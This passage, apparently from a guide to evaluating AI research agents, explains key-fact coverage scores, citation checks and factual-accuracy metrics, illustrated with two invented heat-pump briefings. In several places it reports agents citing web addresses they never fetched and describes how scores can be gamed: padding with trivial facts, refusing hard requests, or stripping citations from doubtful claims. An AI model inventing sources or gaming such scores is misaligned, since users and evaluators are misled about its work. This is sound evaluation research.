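*An Exam-based Evaluation Approach Beyond Traditional Relevance Judgments* (2024) describes two other ways of matching nuggets, by comparing short runs of words or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Evaluators now often use a language model for all of the matching, because it can match a fact even when the report and the list share no words.

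TREC tested this in its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and writes an answer from what it finds. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe the grader, AutoNuggetizer. It used GPT-4o in four steps:

1. Read the relevant documents and build a list of up to 30 facts, each 1 to 12 words long.
2. Label each fact vital or okay, and keep the 20 most important.
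3. Read each answer and mark every fact as supported, partially supported or not supported.
4. Divide the number of fully supported vital facts by the number of vital facts.

"Supported" here means the answer states the fact, whether or not its citations back it up. Partial support gets no credit in the main score.

NIST's assessors did the same work by hand for 45 submissions. For 36 questions they edited a list of facts drafted by the model, which took about an hour per question. For another 20 they wrote the list from scratch, which took about two and a half hours per question. They then matched the facts themselves. The fully automatic ranking of submissions correlated with the human ranking at τ = 0.89 on the edited lists and 0.73 on the lists written from scratch.

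Agreement was much weaker on single questions. With edited lists, the average τ within a question was 0.49. It rose to 0.66 when the model only did the matching, using the list the assessors had edited. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the method is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers. An evaluator could reasonably use it to choose between two agents after many tasks, but not as the only basis for deciding whether one briefing is good enough to send to the council.

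Very weak systems can also inflate the agreement between human and automatic assessment, because any grader can rank them last. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which τ between the two was 0.89 across 75 systems but only 0.51 among the top 20.

A model can grade more strictly or more leniently than people. On the edited lists in 2024, assessors marked 35.6% of facts as fully supported and the model marked 27.2%. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. GPT-4.1 gave higher scores than the assessors to all 20 submissions that both had graded. The assessors gave their top two submissions 0.39 and 0.37, while the model gave them 0.48 and 0.50, which reversed their order. The models, questions and submissions all changed between the two years, so the cause of the difference is unclear.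 A coverage score of 0.5 from one grader therefore can't be compared with 0.5 from another.

The gap was larger in RAGTIME, a TREC track in which systems write reports from news in four languages. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) counted a key fact only if the citations also supported the sentence that stated it. The submission with the highest coverage under human grading scored 0.23, while the automatic grader, which used an older open model, gave it 0.43. The automatic grader was also more lenient about citations, so not all of the difference came from matching facts.

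The instructions to the model should state that naming a topic is not enough. When Upadhyay and colleagues had models grade documents for relevance, they included the rule that "mere mentions or vague references do not qualify". The facts on the list must also be specific. If a listed fact is only "grid capacity matters", Report A's sentence calling grid capacity an important consideration will satisfy it, and the check will be no better than a keyword search.

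Adding a label for contradiction would also help. Under TREC's three labels, a briefing that misstates the grid's capacity is graded the same as one that omits it, although the wrong figure could do the council more harm.

### Where the list comes from

The most trustworthy lists usually come from people who have read the evidence. In *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, Mayfield, Yang and colleagues (2024) have an assessor write each key fact as a question with acceptable answers, and link every answer to a document that supports it. Listing the acceptable answers makes it easy to allow for the same fact written in different forms. Li and colleagues give the example of the Statue of Liberty's height, which can be written as 305 feet or 93 meters.

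Experts can also record that a fact is unavailable. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research tasks about companies and industries, includes questions that no authoritative source answers. An agent scores 1 for explaining that no figure is available and 0 for giving a precise figure. The key facts for a council briefing might need an entry like this if nobody has counted the local installers trained to fit heat pumps.

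Taking the list from one reference document is much quicker. *FreshStack* (Thakur, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to extract key facts from single question-and-answer pairs on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. This method suits a narrow technical question with an accepted solution. It is less suited to a briefing on heat pumps, because one document leaves things out and gives more weight to whatever its author cared about.

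Using several documents reduces this problem. Li and colleagues' system, DoGMaTiQ, summarizes each document, writes one to six questions and answers from each summary, merges the duplicates and keeps the top 20. One way it ranks them is by counting how many documents mention a fact. The idea comes from the pyramid method, an older way of grading summaries that gives more weight to facts found in more of the reference texts. Counting can make a minor fact look important when many articles repeat the same press release. Replacing human-written lists with DoGMaTiQ's produced a similar ranking of systems, with a τ of 0.73. When a model also did the matching, τ with fully human grading was 0.51.

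A model can also write the list from the request alone, without reading any documents. This takes the least work, but the agent may be built on a similar model and tend to produce the same facts. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) warns that a capable system can reproduce or approximate a model-written list. The agent would then score well because it resembles the grader, and both could miss the same fact. Li and colleagues found that basing the list on documents and using a different family of models protected against this in their test.

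All of these lists go out of date, just as reference answers do. TREC avoids the problem by having every system search the same fixed collection of documents, but agents usually search the live web. *DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from current events and updates them regularly, but its 150 tasks took more than 500 hours of human work. It takes less work to store a date and a source with each fact, and to recheck the facts that can change before using the list again.

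### Why coverage needs a counterweight

A coverage score never goes down when an agent adds text. RAGTIME asked for reports on the same subjects at two length limits, 2,000 and 10,000 characters. One system's coverage under the automatic grader rose from 0.50 at the shorter limit to 0.64 at the longer one. Its longer reports stated more of the facts, which may be what the user wanted, but the score would have risen just as much if the rest of the added text had been useless.

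The simplest way to counter this is to limit length. The 2024 and 2025 retrieval-augmented generation tracks allowed 400 words, and RAGTIME cut off reports at the limit before grading them. RAGTIME also combined coverage with the share of sentences that their citations supported. This penalizes unsupported sentences but not irrelevant ones, so adding a well-cited paragraph on an irrelevant topic, such as Roman underfloor heating, would raise the council briefing's score.

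To catch that paragraph, a judge has to decide whether each part of the report helps answer the request. Upadhyay and colleagues had models grade documents from 0 to 4, with instructions to subtract one level for some irrelevant material and two for a lot. An evaluator could use a similar rule for reports. The judge should compare the text with the request rather than with the list of key facts, because a report may include something useful that the list's author did not think of.

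### The two briefings, fact by fact

For the council, an energy adviser writes one key fact for each of the ten terms. A model then checks both briefings against these facts, and the adviser confirms the results. All the facts in the table are invented.

| Term | Key fact | Term in A | Fact in A | Term in B | Fact in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation cost | A heat pump costs 40% more to install than a gas boiler | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
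| Running cost | Annual bills are about the same as with gas | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grid capacity | The network can supply 300 more heat pumps | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Insulation | New homes already have enough insulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noise | Units must be at least one meter from a neighbor's boundary | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Installer shortage | The area has 40 trained installers and needs 100 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
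| Carbon emissions | Emissions from heating fall by 70% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subsidy | A national grant is available until March | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fuel poverty | One local household in eight struggles to pay for heating | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Exemptions | Sites with no outdoor space can apply for an exemption | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Report A states 5 of the 10 facts and Report B states 9. Report A mentions running costs, grid capacity, noise, the installer shortage and fuel poverty, but gives the council no information about them. Report B never uses the phrase "installer shortage", but it gives the number of trained installers and the number needed. It misses only the fact about exemptions, which it mentions without explaining who can apply.

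TREC's formula also gives B the higher score, though its allowance of 100 characters per fact needs changing. At about five characters per word, that is 20 words, too few to explain a fact in a briefing. Dividing the requested 1,500 words among ten facts gives 150 words, or 750 characters, for each. Report A's allowance is then 3,750 characters, but its text is about 8,750, so its precision is 0.43. Report B's text is about 5,500 characters, within its allowance of 6,750, so its precision is 1. With all ten facts counted as vital and β = 3, A scores 0.49 and B scores 0.91.

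B would still lead without the installer shortage and fuel poverty, which someone on the council might say did not belong on the list. A would have 5 of the remaining 8 facts, and B would have 7.

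## Checking citations, from finding them to testing what they support

Report A has 12 citations and Report B has seven. The council officer presumably set a minimum of eight so that the council could trust the briefing. An evaluator can check more directly whether the briefing is trustworthy by using a series of increasingly strict tests. The table shows these tests for one claim, that a heat pump costs 40% more to install than a gas boiler.

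| Test | Procedure | Cost per citation | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report contains a citation | Search the text for links and references | Almost nothing | The agent invented the address |
| The link opens | Request the page | About 2 seconds, or 20 in a browser | The page is not the study that the report names |
| The cited work exists | Compare the author and title with the page or a catalogue | A lookup, sometimes a model call | The study is real but its figure is 14% |
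| The source supports the claim | A model or person reads both | One or more model calls, or minutes of a person's time | The 40% comes from a boiler maker's blog |
| The source is reliable | Classify the publisher and apply a rule for the subject | A model call, plus rules that experts have to write | A good source is mistaken or out of date |

### Finding the citations

The simplest script searches for anything that looks like a web address. It misses references without links, such as "Smith, 2024", picks up addresses in code samples, and counts repeated addresses more than once. In one part of its audit, *GEO-Flag* (2026), a study of web content optimized for AI search, counted 5,272 citations to 2,647 distinct addresses. The council officer asked for eight sources, so the script should count distinct ones.

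A parser, a program that breaks text into its structural parts, can also identify which sentence each citation belongs to. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes one that strips out code, recognizes links, footnotes and numbered references, and merges duplicates. Agents often put a citation at the end of a passage, and the parser attaches it to all the uncited sentences before it. If the agent meant the citation to cover only the last sentence, the earlier ones may fail the support test because the parser wrongly attached the citation to them.

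An agent can pass this first test without doing any research. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) examined cases where models had search tools but answered a research question without using them. A typical answer still cited seven distinct web addresses. The paper counts all of these as invented because the model had fetched nothing. A model might occasionally remember a real address from its training, but the answer would get full credit under a citation count either way.

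The transcript can reveal this problem. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, use code to check whether an agent visited relevant sites. However, requiring a visit to every cited page would be too strict. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, ran two agents 18 times each, and one never opened a page. It wrote its reports from search results, and its citation records included excerpts from the sources. Some of those excerpts may well have supported the claims. A missing visit is a good reason to check a citation first, but it doesn't prove that the citation is bad.

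### Opening the links

When a program requests a page, the server returns a status code, such as 404 for "not found" or 403 for "forbidden". In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) count a link as dead if it returns an error other than 403 or if the connection fails. They then look for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed and they classify the link as stale; otherwise, they classify the address as invented.

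The distinction is useful because stale links suggest the agent searched an out-of-date index, while invented ones suggest the model made up the address. But the archive is incomplete, so a real page it never saved will look invented once the page disappears. Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, partly because they leave out 403 responses, but gaps in the archive push the rates up.

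A 403 usually means the site blocks automated visitors. Rao and colleagues reopened 383 of these links in an automated browser and found that 99.7% led to working sites, although most still showed a paywall or a bot check instead of the page.

A link check can also make the opposite error, which is harder to notice, and pass a link that doesn't lead to the cited content. *ScholarEval* (2025), a study of systems that evaluate research ideas, found that publishers sometimes returned 200, the code for success, for links that didn't lead to the cited paper. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) measured how often a successful response lacks the page's main content. Of 7,293 pages requested in October 2026, 60.2% returned 200, and 20.9% of those responses were automatically labeled unusable. They included bot checks, error pages and page frames whose text loads only when a browser runs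 the site's code. A review of a sample suggested that the labels overstated the problem somewhat.

Zhang also requested random addresses that did not exist. Of the sites that answered, 13.1% returned 200, the status code for success. An invented address on one of those sites would pass a test that checked only the status code.

Cheap checks catch most of these responses. Zhang's best combination flags a response if any of these is true:

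- It has fewer than 930 characters of text.
- A link to a specific page redirects to the site's homepage.
- The text resembles the site's response to a random address.

On a reviewed sample, this caught 79% of unusable pages and wrongly flagged about 6% of usable ones. The grader can then open only the flagged pages in a browser. In Zhang's simulation, this produced as much usable content as opening every page in a browser and took an average of 5.8 seconds per page instead of 20.6.

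### Confirming that the cited work exists

A link can open and still lead to the wrong work. Rao and colleagues describe an early case from Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023), who asked ChatGPT for references on a medical topic. ChatGPT invented all five titles, but the identification numbers it gave belonged to unrelated papers in PubMed, a database of medical research, so a link built from one of those numbers would open a real paper.

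To catch this, the grader compares the author, title and year in the report with those on the page, or looks them up in a catalogue of scholarly publications such as Crossref. The grader should allow small differences, because a real reference may omit a subtitle or give the year of an earlier draft, but allowing too much lets altered references through. Ansari (2026) classified 100 fabricated citations in papers from a leading AI conference and found that 66 were wholly invented and 27 were partly corrupted references. A grader that compared only titles could miss some of those 27.

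A claim can be true even if its citation fails this test. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a benchmark for investment research, describes a report that correctly put the value of the software company Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at $35 billion. But the page it cited could not be found, and the Wayback Machine had no record of it.

### Judging whether the source supports the claim

Another report in *Deep FinResearch Bench* said that Britain's competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. It cited the government's page on the case, which is real, reliable and about that investigation. But the page gives the closing date as 3 November, so a grader will find the error only by comparing the claim with the page's text.

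Graders usually give a model judge the claim and the page, and ask whether the page supports the claim. Long pages cause errors because the judge may not see the relevant part. If the grader passes on only the first 5,000 characters, for example, the judge will reject a correct claim that comes from page 30 of a document. Zhang's grader instead selects the 4,000 characters that best match the claim.

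A yes-or-no verdict can also hide partial support. If a source gives the extra cost as "up to 40%" and the report gives it as "40%", some judges will accept the claim and others won't. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels to separate cases like this from outright fabrication.

### Citation precision and recall

Evaluators usually summarize the verdicts in two figures:

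citation precision = citations that support their claims ÷ all citations

citation recall = claims that their own citations support ÷ all checkable claims

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) and the benchmark ALCE (Gao and colleagues, 2023) were early in applying these measures to generated answers. According to Rao and colleagues, the search engine study found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences from four AI search engines. On one of ALCE's sets of questions, even the best models' answers lacked complete citation support half the time. Both results come from systems that are now several generations old.

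For the council, the evaluator checks every citation in both briefings. Three of A's links don't open, and four of the pages that do open don't support the claims that cite them. Each remaining citation supports one claim.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Citations found | 12 | 7 |
| Links that open | 9 | 7 |
| Citations that support their claims | 5 | 7 |
| Checkable claims in the report | 30 | 20 |
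| Citation precision | 5/12 = 0.42 | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| Citation recall | 5/30 = 0.17 | 7/20 = 0.35 |

B does better on both measures, but its recall is still low because the council can't check 13 of B's 20 claims from the citations. Precision alone wouldn't show this, since an agent can score 1.00 by citing one easy fact and leaving everything else uncited.

Recall also depends on what counts as a checkable claim. "Annual bills are about the same as with gas" clearly needs a source, while "The council faces a difficult decision" does not. Counting five sentences like the second as claims would lower Report B's recall from 0.35 to 0.28. Splitting a sentence that contains two facts also changes the count, so the evaluator should apply the same counting rules to every report.

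### How FACT works

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, apply these ideas to 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. One part of the benchmark, RACE, scores the quality of the writing and analysis. The other part, FACT, checks citations in five steps:

1. A model extracts each statement and the web address cited for it.
2. The model looks for statements that describe the same fact and cite the same address, and keeps only one.
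3. A tool fetches the text of each page.
4. The model judges whether the text supports the statement.
5. The grader calculates citation accuracy and the number of effective citations.

The formulas are:

citation accuracy on one task = supported pairs ÷ all pairs, or 0 if there are none

effective citations = supported pairs across all tasks ÷ number of tasks

A pair is a statement and the address it cites. Citation accuracy is a form of citation precision. The benchmark averages accuracy over tasks, so a report with two citations counts as much as one with 200.

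Du and colleagues tested the judge against human verdicts on 100 randomly chosen pairs. It matched 96% of the "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. This is good agreement, although the sample was small.

The table shows results for four products whose reports Du and colleagues collected in April and May 2025. All four products are old by current standards.

| Agent | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per task |
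|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |

Gemini had by far the most effective citations, but it also had many more bad ones. Dividing effective citations by accuracy suggests about 137 pairs per Gemini report, of which about 25 failed. The same calculation gives Perplexity about 35 pairs, of which three or four failed. Adding bad citations never lowers the number of effective citations, so evaluators should read that number together with accuracy.

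FACT does not measure citation recall. Uncited statements affect neither figure, so an agent could improve its accuracy by removing the citations from its doubtful claims. The method also needs many model calls. Grading Gemini on all 100 tasks, at 137 pairs per report, takes about 13,700 support judgements. Du and colleagues used a cheaper model for this part of the benchmark after finding it nearly as accurate as a more expensive one.

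### Comparing references with a published survey

The tests so far start from the citations the agent chose, so they don't show whether it missed the most important sources. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using published survey papers, which review a field of research, as answer keys.

They collected 678 surveys and chose 100 for the benchmark. For each one, a model wrote a research request that the survey would answer, with a cutoff date so that the agent would use only papers available at the time. Some agents ignored the date and found the survey itself, so Li and colleagues added an instruction not to cite it. The grader opens the links in the agent's report, extracts the titles of scholarly papers and compares them with the survey's references:

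reference precision = papers cited by both ÷ papers the report cites

reference recall = papers cited by both ÷ papers the survey cites

These formulas measure the choice of sources, not whether a source supports a claim. Li and colleagues measure that separately as the match rate. The results below are from July 2025. The last row shows OpenAI's o3, the model behind OpenAI Deep Research, when given ordinary search tools and at most five tool calls.

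| System | References per report | Reference precision | Reference recall | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 9.9 | 0.385 | 0.033 | 78.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 32.4 | 0.145 | 0.036 | 72.9% |
| o3 with search tools | 12.3 | 0.299 | 0.031 | 31.4% |

Recall looks very low, but the surveys cite an average of 153 papers, so a report with ten references could reach only about 0.07 even if all ten matched. Li and colleagues therefore treat recall as a secondary measure. Precision is also imperfect because it penalizes a report for citing a relevant paper that is missing from the survey.

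The two OpenAI systems chose sources of similar quality by these measures, but their match rates were 47 percentage points apart. Finding good sources and reporting them accurately are separate skills, so an evaluator needs to test each one separately.

This method works for literature reviews. The council has no published survey to use as an answer key, but the energy adviser could list a few sources that any good briefing should cite, such as the local network operator's capacity figures.

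### Audits of agents' citations

Several 2026 audits apply these tests on a larger scale. They cover different systems and count failures differently, so their rates can't be ranked against each other.

| Audit | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 23,269 links from ten models and agents | 5–18% were dead, including 3–13% with no archived copy |
| Onweller and colleagues | 14 models on questions drawn from a pool of 130 | 81–100% of links opened, and 24–77% of citations supported their claims |
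| Seo and colleagues | 761,495 citations from ten models with web search | 30.6% misrepresented the source |
| *Deep FinResearch Bench* | Investment reports by research agents | 10–20% of claims could not be verified from their citations |

Rao and colleagues used reports that Du and colleagues had collected for DeepResearch Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rates, with 18.5% of its links dead and 13.3% apparently invented. For OpenAI Deep Research, the figures were 10.1% and 3.5%. Combining the two, they report that research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary web search. But 73% of the agents' links came from Gemini, so the combined rate mostly reflects one product.

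Dead links are also easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks links and let them correct their answers. GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the other two models also ended below 1%. Once agents have such a tool, the link test will no longer separate good reports from bad ones.

Checking whether links open distinguished few of the models that Onweller and colleagues tested. All of GPT-5.4's links opened, and 93.7% of its citations led to a page on the right topic, but only 47.7% supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support rate, at 76.8%.

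Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. At every limit, at least 92% of links opened. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble keeping track of so much material. Their experiment doesn't test that explanation directly, but it shows that more searching can make citations worse with almost no change in the results of a link check.

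These support rates are much lower than FACT's, but the two were measured differently, so the gap doesn't mean citations got worse between 2025 and 2026. Onweller and colleagues failed a citation if the judge was uncertain, and their parser's rule about earlier sentences probably added some failures. FACT used a different judge and removed repeated facts.

### Judging whether the source is reliable

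A cited source can support a claim and still be unreliable. Seo and colleagues test for this by classifying the subject of the question and the type of source, then looking up the combination in an expert-validated table of scores from 1 to 5. A personal blog may be acceptable for a question about cooking but not for one about medicine. By this test, 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable types of source.

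The models that represented their sources most faithfully did not always choose the most suitable ones. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in 12.3% of citations, but 30.1% of its citations came from unsuitable types of source. GPT-5 misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations, but only 8.0% came from unsuitable types. The two tests rank these models in opposite orders, so an evaluator who ran only one could not infer the other ranking from it.

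Scoring sources by type is fast and consistent, but it will pass a poor study in a respectable journal and fail a specialist's excellent blog. It also doesn't check whether each source is right. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, concludes that no current benchmark audits the full chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. Seo and colleagues come close, although they judge reliability only by type. Even a reliable source can be wrong, so a well-cited claim may still be false.

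### Pages that the grader cannot read

Every test after the first depends on reading the cited page, and graders often can't. Seo and colleagues retrieved pages from only 58.3% of the distinct web addresses in their audit. An evaluator can leave unreadable pages out of the score, count them as failures or give them partial credit, and this choice can change which agent scores highest.

In Rao and colleagues' data, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links on a separate set of questions went to Reddit, a discussion site that limits automated visits, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited no Reddit pages.

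| Treatment of Reddit links | GPT-5.1's dead links | Claude Sonnet 4.5's dead links |
|---|---|---|
| Count as working | 8.5% | 9.4% |
| Leave out | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| Count as dead | 26.7% | 9.4% |

GPT-5.1 looks slightly better under the first rule and much worse under the third. The first rule is the most accurate here, because Rao and colleagues opened a sample of the Reddit links by hand and found they worked.

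Counting blocked pages as failures, as Onweller and colleagues do, penalizes agents for citing sites that keep out automated visitors. In Rao and colleagues' data, these were mostly academic publishers, so an agent could lose points for citing journals. Excluding blocked pages causes a different bias. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, excluded the 11.7% of cited pages it could not read, and notes that this underrepresents sites that block automated access. If unreadable pages are excluded, an agent could also benefit from citing pages the grader can't open.

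The worst option is to treat a blocked page as if it were the source. In 2026, Zhang refetched cited pages that had supported their claims in 2023. When the grader accepted every response with a status of 200, 21.9% of the pages seemed to no longer support their claims. After Zhang removed error messages, bot checks and half-loaded pages, the figure was 5.8%.

For Report A, the evaluator has five citations that support their claims, four that don't and three whose pages did not open. The possible scores are:

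| Treatment of the three unread pages | Calculation | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 5/12 | 0.42 |
| Give half credit | (5 + 1.5)/12 | 0.54 |
| Leave out | 5/9 | 0.56 |
| Count as supporting | 8/12 | 0.67 |

Each rule depends on an assumption about pages nobody has read. Leaving those pages out gives the same score as assuming they support their claims as often as the other nine do. Giving them half credit amounts to assuming that half of them do, which has no better basis unless the evaluator has checked a sample.

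It is better to find out why each page could not be read. The grader can retry it in a browser, look for an archived copy and pass the remaining cases to a person. A paywalled page should get its own label, "could not check", rather than "unsupported". The label should also state the reason. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a model judge marked 2.74% of 6,852 citations as unverifiable, and blocked access caused at least 23.9% of those cases. The rest may include citations that the judge could read but not decide on.

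If many pages are still unread, the evaluator can report the lowest and highest possible scores, which for Report A are 0.42 and 0.67. Here the council officer tries the three links by hand. All three return "not found", and the archive has no copies. The council can't use those citations whether or not the agent invented them, so they count as failures and A's precision stays at 0.42.

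## Checking whether the claims are true

A cited page can support a claim and still be mistaken, out of date or based on an unusual case. Suppose Report A says that builders complete 600 new homes a year in the area and cites a government page from 2021 with that figure, but the number has since fallen to 350. The link opens, the publisher is reliable and the page supports the claim, but the council gets the wrong number.

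DailyReport (Han et al.) measured this problem in 14 systems, scoring the accuracy of the cited sources separately from how well the claims matched them. All 14 systems did better at matching their sources than at choosing accurate ones. The gap was largest for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, which scored 0.858 for matching and 0.550 for source accuracy.

A citation check also can't show whether uncited claims are true, and 13 of Report B's 20 claims have no citation. The evaluator also needs to measure factual accuracy, which is the share of all checkable claims, cited or not, that are true.

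### The standard procedure

Most graders of factual accuracy follow five steps:

1. Split the report into claims that evidence could confirm or refute, leaving out opinions and advice.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense without the rest of the report.
3. Search for evidence without relying on the report's own sources.
4. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

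For example, a briefing might say, "It closes in March, and only 40 local installers have the training." The first of the two claims in this sentence becomes "The national heat pump grant closes in March 2027", because a search for "it closes in March" would find nothing useful. Table cells also need context, so Han and colleagues tell their model to treat each cell as a separate claim and add the row and column headings, since "40%" means nothing on its own.

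A grader who searches independently can still end up at the report's own source, or at several sites that copied it. Five copies of one press release are one piece of evidence, so the grader should look for the original data behind important claims.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia:

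FActScore = facts that Wikipedia supports ÷ all facts in the biography

FActScore splits sentences into individual facts because about 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts. Of ChatGPT's facts, 58.3% were supported, compared with 71.5% for Perplexity, which could search the web. Perplexity cited sources for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a citation didn't indicate that a sentence was supported. All three systems tested were also less accurate toward the end of a biography, so a grader that checks only the opening will probably overestimate accuracy.

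Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built automatic graders. The best grader for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. But the grader that came closest for two of the systems was less accurate on individual facts than another grader. Its overall score was close because the false facts it marked true offset the true facts it marked false. An evaluator who wants to tell the council which claims are false therefore has to test the grader's individual verdicts as well as its average.

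SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checked claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia, so it could check more than biographies. It added steps to rewrite vague claims and drop irrelevant ones. It also lowered the scores of responses with few supported claims.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that outside evidence could settle, while FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including statements such as "I am 1000% better." It reads each sentence together with its neighbors, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Annotators compared its lists of claims with SAFE's 360 times and preferred SAFE's only 26 times. However, Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save time, and that check might have removed some of the claims the annotators disliked.

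Researchers still use VeriScore with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, runs it with GPT-5.

### Errors in splitting

SAFE extracted four claims from one statement about a museum: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and it is one of the best in the world. If the statement is true, the report gets credit for it four times. Trivial claims, such as "3.2 is a number", also inflate the score. A report with 8 true claims out of 10 scores 0.80, and adding 10 trivial but true claims raises its score to 18/20, or 0.90.

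Splitting can also remove the part of a claim that matters most. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that a 1968 championship win "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A grader could confirm both the win and the reputation without finding evidence that one strengthened the other. Similarly, "The grant caused installations to double" might be split into two true claims, that there was a grant and that installations doubled. The grader would never test the causal claim, which is the one the council would act on.

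Longer claims avoid this problem but are harder to verify, because a single search result may not cover every part. A reasonable compromise is to separate unrelated facts but keep causes, comparisons, dates and conditions attached to the facts they qualify. The evaluator can then compare a sample of the extracted claims with the report to see what information was lost in splitting.

### Claims with no evidence either way

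Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims using up to ten search results for each.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| No evidence on at least part of the claim | 128 | 40% |
| Conflicting evidence | 7 | 2.2% |

VeriScore labels all the claims in the last three rows "unsupported". The evidence contradicted only 9 of those 144 claims, so a score of 55% does not mean that the other 45% are false. The annotators saw short extracts from search results rather than full pages, and a more thorough search would probably have settled some of the undecided claims.

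A grader can count undecided claims as failures or leave them out of the score, as with unreadable pages. Suppose a report has 10 supported claims, 2 contradicted ones and 8 undecided ones. It scores 10/20 (0.50) if the undecided claims count as failures and 10/12 (0.83) if they are left out.

Leaving undecided claims out of the score rewards an agent for making claims nobody can check, but counting them as failures penalizes accurate local information that is hard to find online, such as the number of trained installers in the area. It is better to publish the share of undecided claims next to the score and have a person check any that could affect the council's decision.

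### Why a short, cautious report can score well

A report that states five safe facts and stops can get a perfect FActScore. The measure also ignores biographies that a system declines to write, so refusing difficult requests can raise its average. Min and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They cite a largely accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of facts alongside the score.

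SAFE and VeriScore build the number of claims into the score:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

recall = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. VeriScore sets it to the median number of claims in the responses it is comparing. If K is 20, a report with five claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40.

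The target of K true claims lowers the score of a very short report, but it can also penalize a brief answer to a simple question if other models write at length. Any true claim counts toward K, so adding 15 facts about Roman underfloor heating would raise the five-claim report's score from 0.40 to 1.00. A list of key facts is a better check for important omissions.

### What revision does to citations

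Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, a study first released in January 2026, use two measures that are easy to mistake for tests of truth:

citation faithfulness = supported claims ÷ claims with a citation

claim groundedness = supported claims ÷ all claims

A claim counts as supported only if its cited pages support it. An uncited claim therefore lowers groundedness even if it is true, and a false claim raises both scores if its cited source contains the same error. The two scores are similar to citation precision and citation recall.

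Chen, Li and colleagues had five agents write reports on three sets of research questions and then revise the reports. A model playing the user asked for a missing piece of content or a change of format, or told the agent to reflect on the report and revise it. The agents made more than 90% of the requested content changes but damaged other parts of their reports. On average, 31% of the rubric items that the first draft had at least partly covered received lower scores after a request for content, compared with 21% after a request about format.

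Citations usually got worse too. The table shows averages for an open-source agent from LangChain on one set of questions, before and after a request for content.

| | First draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 60.4 | 63.1 |
| Claims with a citation | 37.0 | 27.8 |
| Supported claims | 30.4 | 20.2 |
| Citation faithfulness | 82.6% | 73.5% |
| Claim groundedness | 51.8% | 32.4% |

Groundedness fell about twice as far as faithfulness because the agent added claims while dropping citations. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research declined the most. When told to reflect and revise, it removed every citation from 68% of its reports, and its groundedness fell by as much as 59 percentage points. The claims may have been as true as before, but readers could no longer check them. Another agent, DR Tulu, was much steadier, and neither measure changed by as much as 7 points.

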